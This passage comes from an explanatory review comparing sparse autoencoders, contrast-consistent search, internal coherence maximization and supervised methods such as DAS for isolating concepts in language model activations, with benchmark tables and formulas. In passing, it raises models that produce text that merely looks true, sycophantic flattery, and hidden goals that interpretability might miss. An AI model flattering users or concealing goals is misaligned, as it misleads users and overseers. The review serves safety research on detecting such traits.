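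Their experiments used existing or newly constructed sets of pairs. They scored each method by its mean correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the learned dimensions correlate perfectly with the labelled concepts. The results below are for the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. GemmaScope is Google's public collection of SAEs for that family of models.

| Pairs | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope SAE | Linear probe (uses labels) |
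|---|---|---|---|
| Words, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words, two correlated concepts, one changes at a time | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Biographies labelled by gender and profession | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The large advantage over the SAE appears where the data were built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, with two correlated concepts that change one at a time. On refusal, the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. The probe, which uses labels, does far better on sycophancy and refusal, the two entries most like the behaviours safety researchers care about.

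The experiments also depart from the proof in ways that weaken the guarantee. The proof uses the number of active latents, but training uses the sum of their sizes, as SAEs do. The proof also assumes that the number of latents equals the number of varying concepts, which nobody knows for real text. When Joshi and colleagues used more latents than varying concepts, the correlation scores dropped substantially, although steering accuracy improved. They describe their evidence as preliminary and don't claim that their method beats SAEs in general.

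### Searching for truth by its logic

Researchers have both proved something about unsupervised search and tested it in language models for one behaviour, telling truth from falsehood. This behaviour suits unsupervised search because it is hard to label what a model represents as true. People can label the facts they know, but a future model may encode facts that nobody can check. Training it on human judgements could teach it to produce text that merely looks true.

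Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to find the feature for truth in a language model by its logical structure. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, and they expected few other features to have this structure. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text $x^+$ that ends in "Yes" and another $x^-$ that ends in "No". CCS then records the model's activations on both texts.

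The most obvious difference between the two activations is the final word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and does the same for "No". It then trains a linear probe that converts each activation into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the text is true. For each question the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCS}} = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

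Neither term uses the correct answer. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging film reviews and answering questions about a passage. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the model directly gave the right answer 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after an adjustment that balanced its two answers. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the adjusted answers and that probe.

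A test with misleading prompts came closer to the original aim. The researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions to encourage the model to keep giving wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations evidently still contained the right answers when the outputs were wrong.

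The scoring of CCS still used a small amount of supervision. The loss barely changes if "true" and "false" swap places, so CCS finds two groups of answers without determining which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which means they used labels to choose one bit per test. They sketch a way to avoid this in principle by using statements joined with "and".

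### Any yes-or-no property will do

The argument for CCS assumed that few other features have the logical structure of truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions can have this structure.

Choose any property $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe that outputs $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The loss is then

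$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0 + 0 .$$

The first bracket cancels, and the second term is zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero. Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a lower loss, yet this one answers "yes" exactly when the question has an even number of letters. A second theorem shows that any probe's answers can be changed to any chosen pattern without changing the loss, provided the loss is slightly corrected to treat 0 and 1 alike.

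The original motivation for CCS was that truth must be consistent under negation, but other properties can satisfy this test too. CCS builds the negation into the data by adding "Yes" and "No" to the same question, so a probe can get a perfectly consistent result by combining that last word with any other property of the question.

These theorems concern arbitrary functions, but the actual probe is linear and can use only what the activations contain. It might be unable to count letters, for example. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that bad probes with optimal loss exist, not that training finds them. The probe that training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the optimiser, and none of these gives us reason to expect one that tracks truth.

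### Bananas, sheds and Alice

They therefore ran experiments to see what training finds. The main ones used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, and repeated each method with 50 random seeds. Besides CCS, they tested PCA and k-means clustering, two standard techniques with no built-in rule about negation.

The simplest experiment used film reviews. CCS and the other methods separated positive from negative reviews well with a normal prompt. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means mostly separated the prompts by the added word instead. The CCS probes fell into two groups, and a substantial number of them distinguished the two words with 100% accuracy.

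The next experiment used an opinion, since no real dataset would contain anything as crude as the previous example. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and included her verdict, which was randomly positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's verdict but not the reviewer's. Plots of the activations showed a split for each opinion, and the split for Alice's was more obvious. A supervised probe still predicted the reviewer's verdict well, so the activations still contained that information.

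In a subtler version, the prompt showed that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers when a text is about a company, but it didn't include her answer to the question at hand. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, and the others gave the right one. The probes differed only in their random starting points. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer in this version.

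The instruction-tuned model T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the methods clearly followed it. The methods also may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe could just be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one Alice used.

Under both explanations, the practical problem is that the search finds the most prominent feature. CCS and PCA agreed with each other more often than their accuracies alone would predict, although PCA does not test for consistency. Scott Emmons had earlier found that PCA was about 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original results. CCS's success therefore seems to come mostly from the paired texts, which make truth stand out, rather than from the logical constraints in its loss.

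A prompt can change which features are most prominent even when no one has deliberately added a distraction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the methods did worse under a plain prompt than under one that told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid myths. Without labels to show which prompt works better, a user would have no principled reason to prefer either.

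### Eliciting labels from the model itself

Newer methods perform much better than CCS. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which works with the model's predictions rather than its activations. It searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. For a dataset $D$ of texts $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$, the score to maximise is

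$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - \mathcal{I}(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label after seeing all the other labelled examples. The term $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without $\mathcal{I}(D)$, ICM can get a high score by giving every example the same label.

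Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and builds from there. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, which helps it recover from poor initial labels. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

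| Task | ICM | Reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking answers to maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Recognising misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human judgement each) | 53.0% |

The models were from Meta's Llama 3 family. On the first two tasks, ICM nearly matched fine-tuning on correct labels. Wen and colleagues at first suspected an error, so they removed the labels from the data files and had a colleague reproduce the findings with separate code. They also tested labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random mistakes. These worked less well, perhaps because ICM's mistakes fit the model's understanding of the task better. The benchmarks could also have been in Llama's training data, which is harder to rule out. A separate experiment on private data makes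 this less worrying. In it, an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained without human preference labels matched, on average, one trained with them. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgements, which are less clear-cut. They used it to label three benchmarks with four language models, and found that it outperformed all the pretrained models and chatbots they compared it with.

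Wen and colleagues argue that predicting labels from one another overcomes the objection to CCS. This excludes many arbitrary patterns, but not all of them. For example, labels based on the number of letters in a question are consistent, but a language model would have difficulty predicting them from examples. Labels that always copy Alice's opinions would still get a high score, because a model can easily learn that pattern from a few examples.

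Alice is also less of a threat to ICM because its prompt names the concept. Each example contains a phrase such as "I think this Claim is" followed by true or false. This wording indicates which pattern to look for, which would make truth more prominent than most alternatives. But because ICM needs a named concept, it can help when people can't supply the labels, but it can't find behaviours that nobody has thought of. It also produces labels rather than a feature. To find a direction in the activations, a researcher would have to train a supervised method on those labels and then check separately that the direction is disentangled.

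ICM's inventors showed where it fails by making up a preference for poems that mention the sun. They used ICM to label pairs of poems, asking the model only which poem in each pair was better. The labels matched the preference no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The labels may have been perfectly coherent, but they described some other concept.

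Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the objection more broadly. They argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy because no other feature is more prominent than truth, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that lacked each of these properties, then tried a range of standard unsupervised methods and methods that train on easy questions and apply the result to hard ones. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods only partly helped.

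The objection to CCS still applies to its successors, though it is weaker than it was in 2023. An unsupervised method can now nearly match correct labels when the concept has a name and the data contain no stronger competing feature. If the data do contain one, none of the tested methods can be relied on to ignore it.

### What the proofs leave open

None of these proofs shows that a search will fail in a particular case. Locatello's theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible way of generating the data, but a language model is only one case, and sparsity may happen to suit it. There is no theoretical reason for CCS to find the truth, yet it often did so on ordinary datasets. Such successes are evidence about the models and datasets involved, but weaker evidence that a search for a different behaviour would work, because something other than that behaviour may be more prominent.

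The positive results provide a guarantee only if their assumptions hold, and some of those assumptions are as hard to check as the answer itself. For example, a researcher would need a list of the concepts to verify that each one sometimes changes without the others.

A more modest aim is for an unsupervised method to produce a short list of candidates, from which people pick the right one. Collin Burns proposed this for truth, arguing that only a few features in a model would behave like truth. In the best case, each question with a known answer could halve the list, so ten questions might be enough for 1,000 candidates. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model predicts internet text better if it represents the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs is roughly as consistent as the truth.

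Telling the candidates apart may be a bigger problem than the length of the list. If one candidate represented the truth and another represented what well-informed people believe, the two would agree on nearly every question that people could label. They would differ on questions where people are wrong or don't know the answer, which are the questions the method was meant to answer.

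## Tests on tasks whose attributes are known in advance

Researchers also test methods on tasks where they already know which attributes matter, such as a city's continent, because candidate features are much easier to tell apart when the answers are known. A method that can't isolate a city's continent is unlikely to isolate a hidden goal. Success is weaker evidence, because a continent may be much more prominent in a model's activations than a goal the model rarely acts on.

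### How RAVEL scores a feature

RAVEL, the benchmark behind the Paris test, scores each half of that test separately. Let $A(E)$ be the value of attribute $A$ for entity $E$. For example, if $A$ is continent and $E$ is Tokyo, $A(E)$ is Asia. Let $x_A$ be a prompt that asks for attribute $A$ of entity $E$, and let $x'$ be a text that mentions another entity, $E'$. Let $\mathrm{II}(F, x_A, x')$ be the token that the model outputs on $x_A$ after an interchange intervention sets the feature $F$ to its value on $x'$.

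Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended:

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A, F) = \Pr\big[\,\mathrm{II}(F, x_A, x') = A(E')\,\big].$$

Iso, short for isolation, is the share of swaps that leave another attribute $B$ as it was, averaged over all the other attributes in the set $\mathcal A$:

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A, F) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A| - 1} \sum_{B \neq A} \Pr\big[\,\mathrm{II}(F, x_B, x') = B(E)\,\big].$$

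The Disentangle score is the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A, F) = \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A, F) + \mathrm{Iso}(A, F)\big].$$

Huang and colleagues average this score over the attributes of each entity type, and then over the five types.

A Disentangle score, which averages Cause and Iso, has to be well above 50% before it is evidence that a method has separated anything. Llama2-7B answers about 95% of the benchmark's prompts correctly without intervention, so a swap that changed nothing would have an Iso of about 95% and a Cause near zero, apart from cases where the two entities happen to share a value. Its Disentangle score would be about 48%. A swap that replaced everything perfectly would have a high Cause and an Iso near zero, and would score about 50%.

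The benchmark also tests whether a feature generalises, in two ways. For the entity split, Huang and colleagues randomly assign half of the entities to the training set, a quarter to the development set and a quarter to the test set, and keep the prompt templates the same. A continent feature learned from cities such as Paris then has to work on cities that were not in the training data. For the context split, they divide the templates in the same proportions and keep the entities the same, so the feature has to work with new wording.

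### Training on the swap itself

Distributed alignment search (DAS) fits a subspace to such swaps and leaves the language model's own weights fixed. If $P_F$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer after a swap in the subspace, DAS minimises the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Cause}} = -\log P_F\big(A(E') \mid x_A, x'\big).$$

Nothing in this loss measures what happens to "French", so multi-task DAS adds a term for every attribute that should stay fixed:

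$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{Cause}} - \frac{1}{|\mathcal A| - 1} \sum_{B \neq A} \log P_F\big(B(E) \mid x_B, x'\big).$$

The subspaces that Huang and colleagues tried ranged from 32 to 2,048 dimensions.

The two parts of this loss are smooth versions of Cause and Iso, so multi-task DAS trains on almost exactly what the benchmark measures, while an SAE trains to reconstruct activations. This gives DAS an advantage, even though the held-out entities and templates prevent it from scoring well by memorising answers.

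Two other supervised methods help show where that advantage comes from. The adversarial probe uses only attribute values, such as the fact that Tokyo is in Asia. It looks for the subspace whose removal makes it hardest for a linear classifier to predict the attribute. Differential binary masking (DBM) trains on the same swaps as DAS but selects individual entries of the activation rather than directions. It also has a multi-task version.

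### The scores on Llama2-7B

The table gives the Disentangle scores, in per cent, that Huang and colleagues reported in 2024. The last column breaks down the result for one attribute, a city's continent, on the entity split.

| Method | Training labels | Entity split | Context split | Continent: Cause / Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | None | 40.5 | 39.5 | – |
| PCA | None | 39.5 | 39.1 | 45.2 / 32.7 |
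| SAE | None | 48.6 | 46.8 | 15.2 / 82.5 |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute values | 48.8 | 50.9 | 21.0 / 89.4 |
| DBM | Expected outputs for the target | 52.2 | 49.8 | 70.0 / 65.9 |
| Multi-task DBM | Expected outputs for all attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 | 68.2 / 72.6 |
| DAS | Expected outputs for the target | 56.5 | 57.3 | 86.4 / 67.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | Expected outputs for all attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 | 69.2 / 92.1 |

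The SAE's average is about what an experimenter would get by not intervening on the model. Its continent feature changed the answer in only 15.2% of swaps. Its country feature changed the country 70.0% of the time, but left the other attributes intact in only 40.4% of swaps.

Even these results depended on attribute labels, which Huang and colleagues used to select the SAE's latents, so a fully unsupervised search for the same features could hardly do better.

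Training on attribute values also helped little. The adversarial probe beat the SAE by only 0.2 points on the entity split and 4.1 on the context split. Multi-task DAS, which trains on counterfactual labels specifying what the model should output after a swap, beat the probe by 11.3 and 14.7. At layer 7, a linear classifier could identify the continent of an unfamiliar city 96% of the time, yet swapping the adversarial probe's subspace at layer 16 changed the model's answer in only 21.0% of cases. The probe seems to have found information about the continent that the model mostly doesn't use to answer, which may explain why it did worse than DAS.

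But counterfactual labels weren't enough. DBM had them and still scored below the probe on the context split, presumably because single entries of the activation don't represent concepts well. The SAE and the probe both scored close to 50%, so the small difference between them is weak evidence that attribute labels add nothing.

The SAE in this comparison was also modest, with 16,384 latents, the original ReLU design and 100,000 training sentences for each entity type. Unlike the other methods, it also introduced some reconstruction error with every swap, because decoding an SAE's latents only approximates the activation, whereas a rotation of the axes can be undone almost exactly.

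Even multi-task DAS, the best supervised method, did poorly on verbs absent from its training data. It changed the target attribute in only 8.8% of swaps, and in only 1.2% when that attribute was the past tense. Almost every verb has its own past tense, so examples such as "wrote" and "looked" may not help much in finding a subspace that also works for "sealed". Continents are easier because the same six values recur across all cities.

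A city's language was also difficult to isolate, and no supervised method could cleanly separate it from the city's country. Multi-task DAS kept the other attributes intact in 90.3% of language swaps under new wording, but it changed the language in only 20.0% of them. Some apparent entanglement comes from the answers themselves. Time zones often have names such as "Asia/Shanghai", which begin with the continent, so changing the continent inside a model might reasonably change its time zone answer too.

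The choice of layer also affects how well a method isolates an attribute. The Iso of the country feature found by multi-task DAS rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Llama2-7B seems to separate a city's attributes gradually, so a good method may find them still mixed together if it is applied at too early a layer.

### Newer SAEs and a larger supervised lead

Llama2-7B dates from 2023, and SAE designs have changed a good deal since the original test. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained and compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, including RAVEL. For RAVEL they used Gemma-2-2B and six attributes: a city's country, continent and language, and a Nobel laureate's country of birth, field and gender.

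Karvonen and colleagues also selected latents with a multi-task mask trained on 7,000 swaps, half for Cause and half for Iso, instead of a classifier trained on attribute values. The SAEs still learned their latents from unlabelled text, but the mask selected among them using the same rich labels as multi-task DAS. The supervised ceiling, multi-task DAS combined with a mask, scored 0.87. Because the model, attributes and selection method all changed, the difference from the 2024 scores doesn't show that SAEs have improved.

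Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL at the usual levels of sparsity. Their latents are arranged in nested groups, and a small group has to reconstruct the activation on its own before larger groups add detail. This training keeps some latents for broad concepts, which helps reduce feature absorption, a problem that arises when one concept implies another. For example, every city in India is in Asia, so an SAE can use fewer active latents if its "Asia" latent stays off for Indian cities and an "India" latent covers both facts. An experimenter who swapped the "Asia" latent would then miss the Indian cities.

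Despite these gains, Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than some rivals on the measure researchers usually use to compare SAEs, the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction improved for all designs, but most got worse at isolating concepts. On RAVEL, SAEs with more than 400 active latents per token did unexpectedly well, although researchers typically use between 20 and 200. This is possibly because strong sparsity packs several concepts into one latent. If so, the sparsity assumption that makes an unsupervised search possible can also make its results less disentangled.

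Karvonen and colleagues also designed a test that removes a concept instead of swapping it. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it learned gender along with profession. They then set to zero the latents most strongly connected with gender and tested the classifier on biographies with every combination of the two. If $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy on profession beforehand, $A_{\text{abl}}$ the accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession, the score is

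$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

Zeroing is demanding because any gender latent left out can still influence the classifier, whereas steering can succeed with just a few of a concept's latents. Matryoshka SAEs were again the best design on Gemma-2-2B, but their advantage disappeared on the much smaller Pythia-160M. The latents were again selected using labels, in this case for gender.

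Supervised methods have improved too. RAVEL's original methods all intervened at the last token of an entity's name, although a model may store an attribute elsewhere. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to choose the location. This network takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the language model's activations on two prompts. It pairs tokens across the prompts, then adjusts a learned subspace to suit the described concept.

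On Llama3-8B, multi-task DAS had an average Disentangle score of 76.0. HyperDAS scored 84.7 with a separate network for each entity type and 80.7 with a single network for all five types. Sun and colleagues did not include an SAE, so their results show progress in supervised methods but not the current gap between those methods and SAEs.

A method as flexible as HyperDAS might also score well without finding the feature. For example, the second network could intervene only on prompts about the target attribute. Cause and Iso would then both be high, even though the network had not learned where the model stores the attribute. Sun and colleagues therefore hid the attribute named in the prompt from the part of the network that chooses where to intervene.

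HyperDAS usually read the attribute from the last token of one entity's name and wrote it to the second-last token of the other's. This also leaves some doubt, because the difference would be unnecessary if both tokens held the same feature in the same way. A version that treated the two prompts alike averaged 76.9, hardly better than multi-task DAS, although most of the drop came from verbs and it did slightly better on cities.

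### A supervised dictionary for one kind of sentence

RAVEL requires one fixed feature to handle an attribute for all entities, so it could underrate an SAE that represents the same information in another useful way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, designed a test that allows for such alternatives. They used labels to build a complete set of features for one task, then measured how closely SAEs could match what those features do.

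In one test, the model had to work out who receives an object. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", it should continue with "Mary". The test used GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, because Wang and colleagues had already traced how it does this. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, detect which name occurs twice and where. Later heads copy the other name to the output.

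Three attributes describe each sentence: the recipient (Mary), the giver (John), and which of them comes first. Makelov and colleagues made a feature for each value of each attribute by averaging. The feature for Mary as recipient is the average activation over all sentences in which she is the recipient, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_{\text{recipient}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb E[a \mid \text{recipient}=\text{Mary}] - \mathbb E[a].$$

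The supervised dictionary approximates an activation by adding three of these features to the overall average:

$$a \approx \hat a = \mathbb E[a] + u_{\text{recipient}} + u_{\text{giver}} + u_{\text{order}}.$$

Simple averages work here because the names and their order vary independently in the dataset. If Mary usually came first, the feature for her name would partly represent the order of the names. For correlated attributes, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the features together by regression.

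To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, Makelov and colleagues subtracted Mary's feature and added Anna's. They compared such edits with a more drastic intervention, which replaces the activations with those from an otherwise identical sentence about Anna. The model gave the same answer under both interventions more than 80% of the time. This established that features with the desired properties exist, so an SAE's failure to provide them can't be explained by their absence from the model. They acknowledge that the result does not show that these three attributes are the only correct description.

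They then trained task SAEs on activations from these sentences alone, and general SAEs on activations from ordinary web text. They compared both with the supervised dictionary in three tests.

**Sufficiency and necessity.** Suppose that an SAE's reconstruction captures everything the model needs for the task. Then replacing the activation $a$ with its reconstruction $\hat a$ should do no harm. Makelov and colleagues measured harm by the logit difference $d$, which is how much more log-probability the model gives to the recipient's name than to the giver's. It averages about 3.3 without intervention. The sufficiency score is the share that survives:

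$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb E[d \text{ after } a \leftarrow \hat a]}{\mathbb E[d \text{ without intervention}]}.$$

Necessity tests whether the reconstruction leaves out anything useful. The experimenters keep only the average activation and the reconstruction error, $\mathbb E[a] + (a - \hat a)$. If the model performs as badly as it does with the average alone, the error contained nothing useful for the task. The task SAEs did significantly worse than the supervised dictionary on these tests, though not disastrously, and the general SAEs did worse still.

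**Sparse control.** A dictionary that reconstructs well may still be useless for changing one attribute at a time. To test this, take the activation $a_s$ from the original sentence and $a_t$ from a sentence that differs only in the attribute to be changed. The SAE gives a list of active latents for each. A search then picks a set $R$ of latents to remove from the first and a set $A$ to add from the second, with at most $k$ latents altogether, so as to minimise

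$$\Big\lVert a_s - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i u_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i u_i - a_t \Big\rVert_2 .$$

Here $u_i$ is a latent's writing direction, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are its values on the two sentences. Trying every combination would take too long, so Makelov and colleagues used a greedy search. They then checked whether the edited model gave the same answer as a model with the full $a_t$.

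This test does not depend on how people interpret the latents. An SAE may divide the information in a way that doesn't match the three attributes, for example with one latent for "Mary or Anna, mentioned first". People may also misinterpret a latent, and latents with no clear meaning can still be useful for control. The search may choose different latents for every sentence, which RAVEL does not allow. The test still requires knowing the attributes, because somebody has to supply the sentence that differs in only one of them.

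The test is informative only if the number of changed latents is small, since changing enough of them could turn any activation into any other. Changing two to six latents in the task SAEs could alter the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient. With the supervised dictionary, it was enough to remove one feature and add one. The general SAEs often required 32 or more changes for any clear effect, and at that point the edit sometimes discarded almost the whole reconstruction.

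As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained task SAEs whose writing directions stayed at their random initial values. These performed much worse than ordinary task SAEs, so the directions the ordinary ones learned were useful. However, the SAEs with random directions did about as well as the general SAEs, which is discouraging because people typically have only a general SAE in practice.

**Interpretability.** The last test does ask what latents mean. For each latent, the researchers looked for a description in terms of the known attributes, such as "Mary is the recipient and comes first", or a group of several names. If a latent is active on a set $F$ of sentences and the description fits a set $D$, they scored the match by

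$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|F \cap D|}{|F| + |D|},$$

which is 1 when the sets are identical. Both kinds of SAE had many latents with good descriptions. For task SAEs, keeping only the latents with an $F_1$ of at least 0.6 preserved much of the model's ability. Editing with latents chosen by their descriptions also worked nearly as well as the search that ignored meanings. In the general SAEs, by contrast, latents could have clear meanings and still give poor control.

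### Features that SAEs miss or break up

Two of the failures seem to come from the SAE's training objective. Makelov and colleagues call one of them feature occlusion. At one attention head, the activation contains both the recipient's name and the giver's. The model uses both, since removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. But across a wide range of settings, the SAEs learned clear latents for many recipients and very few givers.

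The supervised features for recipients are slightly longer vectors than those for givers. The SAEs may have favoured recipients because capturing a larger component lowers reconstruction error more. To test this, the researchers shrank the recipient features in the activations and trained new SAEs. The more they shrank these features, the more givers the SAEs found. The same happened with artificial data built from random vectors of similar lengths.

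An SAE can therefore overlook a concept that matters to the model because another concept in the same activation is slightly larger. The unsupervised searches for truth showed a related weakness when they found Alice's opinion instead. Unsupervised methods could miss a hidden goal in the same way if it had only a small effect on the activations, and the researcher would have no supervised dictionary to reveal the omission.

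The other failure is over-splitting. The order of the names has only two values, so two latents should be enough. SAEs often used ten or more, each active on a small and mostly separate group of sentences with no apparent common meaning. Noise can't fully explain this, because the latents of SAEs trained on different data or from different starting points matched more closely than chance would predict.

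Makelov and colleagues reproduced the splitting problem in artificial data made of two round Gaussian clouds. An ideal SAE would have one latent for each cloud. They showed that a larger SAE that splits the clouds among suitable random latents can have a lower loss than the ideal one, regardless of the weight on the sparsity penalty or the amount of training data. A researcher who steers with only one of the latents for a split attribute may therefore control that attribute in only a fraction of cases.

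### How tuning changed the result

The first experiments had not tried to get the best from SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (2024), Makelov made a more systematic comparison on the same task, indirect object identification (IOI). He tested the original SAE design against two newer ones: the top-k SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents, and the gated SAE, which computes separately whether a latent is active and how active it is.

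Choosing among the trained SAEs with a rule that needs little compute greatly improved control. Top-k SAEs produced edits almost as good as those from supervised features, and top-k and gated SAEs generally beat the other designs. The conference version of the original paper, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), describes these newer designs as competitive with supervised features for disentanglement and control.

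This is the most favourable result for unsupervised features among the tests with known answers, and it shows that results from a poorly tuned SAE are a bad measure of what SAEs can do. Some task-specific SAEs matched the supervised features, but this is easier for them than for general SAEs. Their training sentences all followed the same pattern and varied in little besides the three attributes. Somebody had to understand the task to write such sentences, even though the SAEs were trained without labels.

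The supervised features were also simple averages, which used attribute values, as the probe in RAVEL did, but no training on the results of swaps. That extra training put supervised methods well ahead in RAVEL, so features that match the averages won't necessarily match DAS. Wang and colleagues' earlier analysis of the task also took considerable effort, and a similar test of sycophancy would need a comparable list of what the model represents when it flatters someone.

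### Four concepts with adjustable correlation

In the sentences about Mary and John, the attributes vary independently. Real concepts are often correlated, and an SAE may learn their combination. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025), Mueller and colleagues varied how strongly the attributes were correlated. They used a grammar with random choices to generate 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other).

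The grammar controlled how often two values occurred together, for instance positive sentiment and science. Featurizers were trained on data with different degrees of correlation, while the language model, either Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B, stayed the same. An ideal featurizer would find separate features for sentiment and science even when most of the science sentences were positive.

Probes identified the concepts best, by a substantial margin. Probes and one newer type of SAE performed well until the correlation reached about 0.5. Beyond that, most methods got worse, including the supervised ones. The sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from differences between pairs of sentences, was the best unsupervised method. It remained stable until the two values always occurred together, as its theory predicts. Shruti Joshi, who led the work on that method, also co-wrote this comparison, so an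 independent replication would be valuable.

SAEs trained on large collections of ordinary text identified the concepts about as well as most SAEs trained on the grammar's sentences. On GPT-2 Small, by contrast, task SAEs were clearly better. But the two results come from different tests. Mueller and colleagues measured how well latents correlate with concepts, while the large gap on GPT-2 Small appeared when researchers tried to change the model's answers.

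The researchers measured two properties of how the SAEs represented the four concepts. Disentanglement, used here in a narrower sense, is high if each latent tracks only one concept. Completeness is high if each concept needs only one latent. The SAEs had high disentanglement but low completeness. A classifier that predicted a concept from the latents kept improving noticeably until it had at least ten of them. Latents that each track one concept seem well suited to steering, although a full effect might require several.

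Steering tested this prediction. The latent that best detects a concept in the input isn't always the one that controls it in the output, so Mueller and colleagues didn't choose latents by correlation. They trained a probe to recognise the concept in the model's final layer, then estimated how much each latent contributed to the probe's output $\Pi$. For a latent with value $z_i$, the estimate is

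$$z_i \, \frac{\partial \Pi}{\partial z_i} .$$

This is roughly how much $\Pi$ would fall if the latent were switched off. So the selection used concept labels as well as the model's computation.

Steering with the chosen latents still generally changed several concepts, even when the concepts were uncorrelated in the SAE's training data, so correlation there can't be the only cause. The latents' effects on the activations occupied separate subspaces, so the latents weren't simply pushing the activations in the same directions. One possible explanation is that later layers combine information from those subspaces, so an early change confined to one subspace can affect several concepts in the model's output.

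## Large comparisons on open-ended concepts

RAVEL covers a few kinds of fact, each with a short, checkable answer. Bringing up a topic or adopting a style has no single correct output, so it needs a different kind of test. In January 2025 Wu and colleagues released AxBench, which compares methods on hundreds of such concepts and uses a language model to judge the steered answers. The best supervised methods did much better than SAEs, and researchers still disagree about how much of the gap is due to the SAEs themselves.

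### How AxBench scores detection and steering

AxBench tests the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept is a short English description, such as "terms related to programming errors and error handling". Supervised methods learn from 144 generated examples per concept.

For detection, a method has to tell whether a text contains the concept. It gets about 72 new texts per concept, and some of those without the concept use a related word in another sense. For a concept about rivers, for example, a text might use "bank" to mean a savings bank. The score is the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

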